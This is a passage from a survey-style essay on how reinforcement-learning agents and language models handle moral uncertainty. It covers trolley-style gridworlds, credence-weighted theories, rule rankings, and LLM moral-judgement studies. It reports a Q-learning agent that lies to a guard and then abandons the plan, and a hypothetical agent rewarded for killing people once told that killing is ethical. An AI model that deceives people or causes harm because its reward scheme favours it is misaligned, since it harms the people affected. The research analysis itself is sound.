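An agent that acts one step at a time can also start a plan that it won't finish. In another version of the grid, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. The lie itself doesn't matter under consequentialism. Under deontology it is wrong, but much less wrong than pushing. An agent that lies and then doesn't push has therefore done something wrong under deontology with no benefit under consequentialism.

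An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often told the lie and then didn't push the man. Q-learning assumes that each theory will control all the later moves, so the consequentialist theory voted strongly for the lie to make the push possible, but then lost the vote on pushing. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by training each network to predict what the agent would do next with all the theories voting.

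They also saw repeated decisions as a reason to avoid lotteries. Suppose an agent picks a theory at random at every step, in proportion to its credences, and has 0.1% credence in a theory that favours shutting down the internet for good. The chance that this theory wins at least one of 1,000 draws is about 63%. Drawing only once would help, but they pointed out that different teams would deploy many agents, each with its own draw.

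### How much the experiments establish

These experiments show how the algorithms behave when people supply the scores and credences. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the scores by hand, and they assume that the credences will come from the designer or from a survey of people with a stake in the agent's behaviour. The agent never revises its credences. It also never faced more than ten people on the track, so the experiments didn't test the large numbers that lead to swamping.

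The results are qualitative, with one training run for each variant. Some agents never settled on stable behaviour, and for those the researchers picked the plot they thought most representative. When they gave Nash voters two three-option dilemmas in a row, the behaviour was completely unstable.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) raise a deeper objection to using rewards to represent morality. They argue that a reward is a matter of degree, so it can't directly express whether an act is right or wrong. A single number can also represent only one kind of moral reason, though promises and harms seem to provide different kinds. If you break a promise to have dinner with a friend because you have to save a drowning child, the promise still explains why you should apologise. Giving each theory its own reward, as Ecoffet and Lehman do, only partly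 answers the objection, because each theory's reasons are still combined into one number.

Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss an earlier agent, from David Abel and colleagues, that is unsure whether it should bake a cake for three people or kill them. Before it acts, it can ask a companion which is ethical. If the answer is killing, the agent kills them and earns a reward of 3, whereas baking when that is ethical earns 1. Asking first is the best strategy given those rewards, but calling the rewards ethical doesn't make the killing right.

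### Later agents

Some later researchers have tried to avoid hand-written scores. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) used a language model to evaluate each action from five moral perspectives, including consequentialism and deontology. They combined the evaluations into a reward, giving less weight to perspectives that conflicted with the rest. The tasks were to fetch milk without waking sleeping babies and to rescue people from traffic without crashing, so neither was a true sacrifice dilemma. The language model also made mistakes unrelated to ethics, such as sometimes moving right after writing that a baby was asleep there and that waking it would be wrong.

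Other researchers rank moral rules instead of giving theories credences. *MoralityGym*, by Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), is a set of 98 trolley-style test environments. One is very close to the three-option case, with five people on the main track, three on the side track and one bystander to push. In their worked example, the agent has one rule against causing harm by a personal act such as pushing and another that tells it to minimise deaths. The higher rule gets 200 times the weight of the lower one. Applying their formula to the three options gives these scores, where 1 is the best possible:

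| Higher rule | Push one | Divert onto three | Do nothing, and five die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid personal harm | 0.004 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Minimise deaths | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.005 |

An agent could average these scores, weighted by its credence in each of the two rankings. It would then divert unless its credence in the second ranking was above about 0.72. Rosen and colleagues instead tested how well agents learn a ranking that the designer has already chosen. With personal harm ranked first, an agent trained only to reach its destination averaged 0.41 in this environment, while one that moved at random averaged 0.47. The best agent, trained on its ordinary reward minus a penalty for breaking the rules, averaged 0.93. An agent can therefore learn to follow a ranking fairly well from a single number, even if that number doesn't capture the reasons for the ranking.

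*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) also ranks theories, but allows ties. For every way a plan could turn out, its planner checks whether each theory gives grounds to object, in hindsight, that another plan was foreseeably better. It chooses the plan with the fewest expected objections. The planner compares plans only within each theory, so it needs no common scale across theories.

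Their test case is Hal, who will probably die unless he takes insulin from his neighbour Carla, who may die without it. When the planner gave Hal's and Carla's interests equal rank, it chose to steal, with an expected 0.109 objections. Adding an absolute ban on stealing at the same rank raised the expected objections to 0.237, but the planner still chose to steal. When Carla's interests ranked first, it chose a plan that put her at no risk. The ban therefore didn't override the other theories at equal rank, and it works as an absolute ban only if someone ranks it above them.

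In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) keep MEC but let the credences vary from one action to another. They return to the firefighting robot that Szabo and colleagues used to illustrate swamping, but now it can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need. The robot starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism. It lowers this to 20% when evaluating the insulin option, because it has too little time to predict reliably what saving the insulin would achieve. Saving the insulin then averages 0.2 and saving the patient 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would have made the same choice without the adjustment, since saving the insulin would have averaged only 0.6.

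The adjustment can also make the robot reject an option that scores higher under every theory it considers. In another example, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0 under act utilitarianism, and they score 4 and 3 under a rule-based form of utilitarianism. Because the robot gives the second theory 40% credence when it evaluates the insulin and 87% when it evaluates the patient, the insulin averages 2.2 and the patient 2.61. Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a fault and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. But the patient's average is higher here only because the robot gives more credence to the theory with larger scores when it evaluates the patient. It would be safer to keep the credences fixed and include the doubt about the insulin in the utilitarian score.

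Research on language models has mostly examined their moral judgements without giving them a procedure for combining theories. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) presented models with 27 trolley problems, using one of ten framings at a time, such as utilitarianism, deontology or family loyalty. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models rated the acceptability of moral decisions alone or after a discussion aimed at consensus, and the groups were more utilitarian. These groups are a little like a moral parliament, but their members don't represent theories in proportion to anyone's credences. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues use "moral uncertainty" to mean a model's lack of confidence in its answers to moral dilemmas, rather than credence in several theories.

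*MET* (2026), a method for prompting language models, is closer to the philosophers' procedures. It has the model choose from a list of ways to handle moral uncertainty, such as following the most defensible theory, choosing the answer most likely to be right, or maximising expected value. In the footbridge case, this choice could determine whether the model recommends pushing the man.
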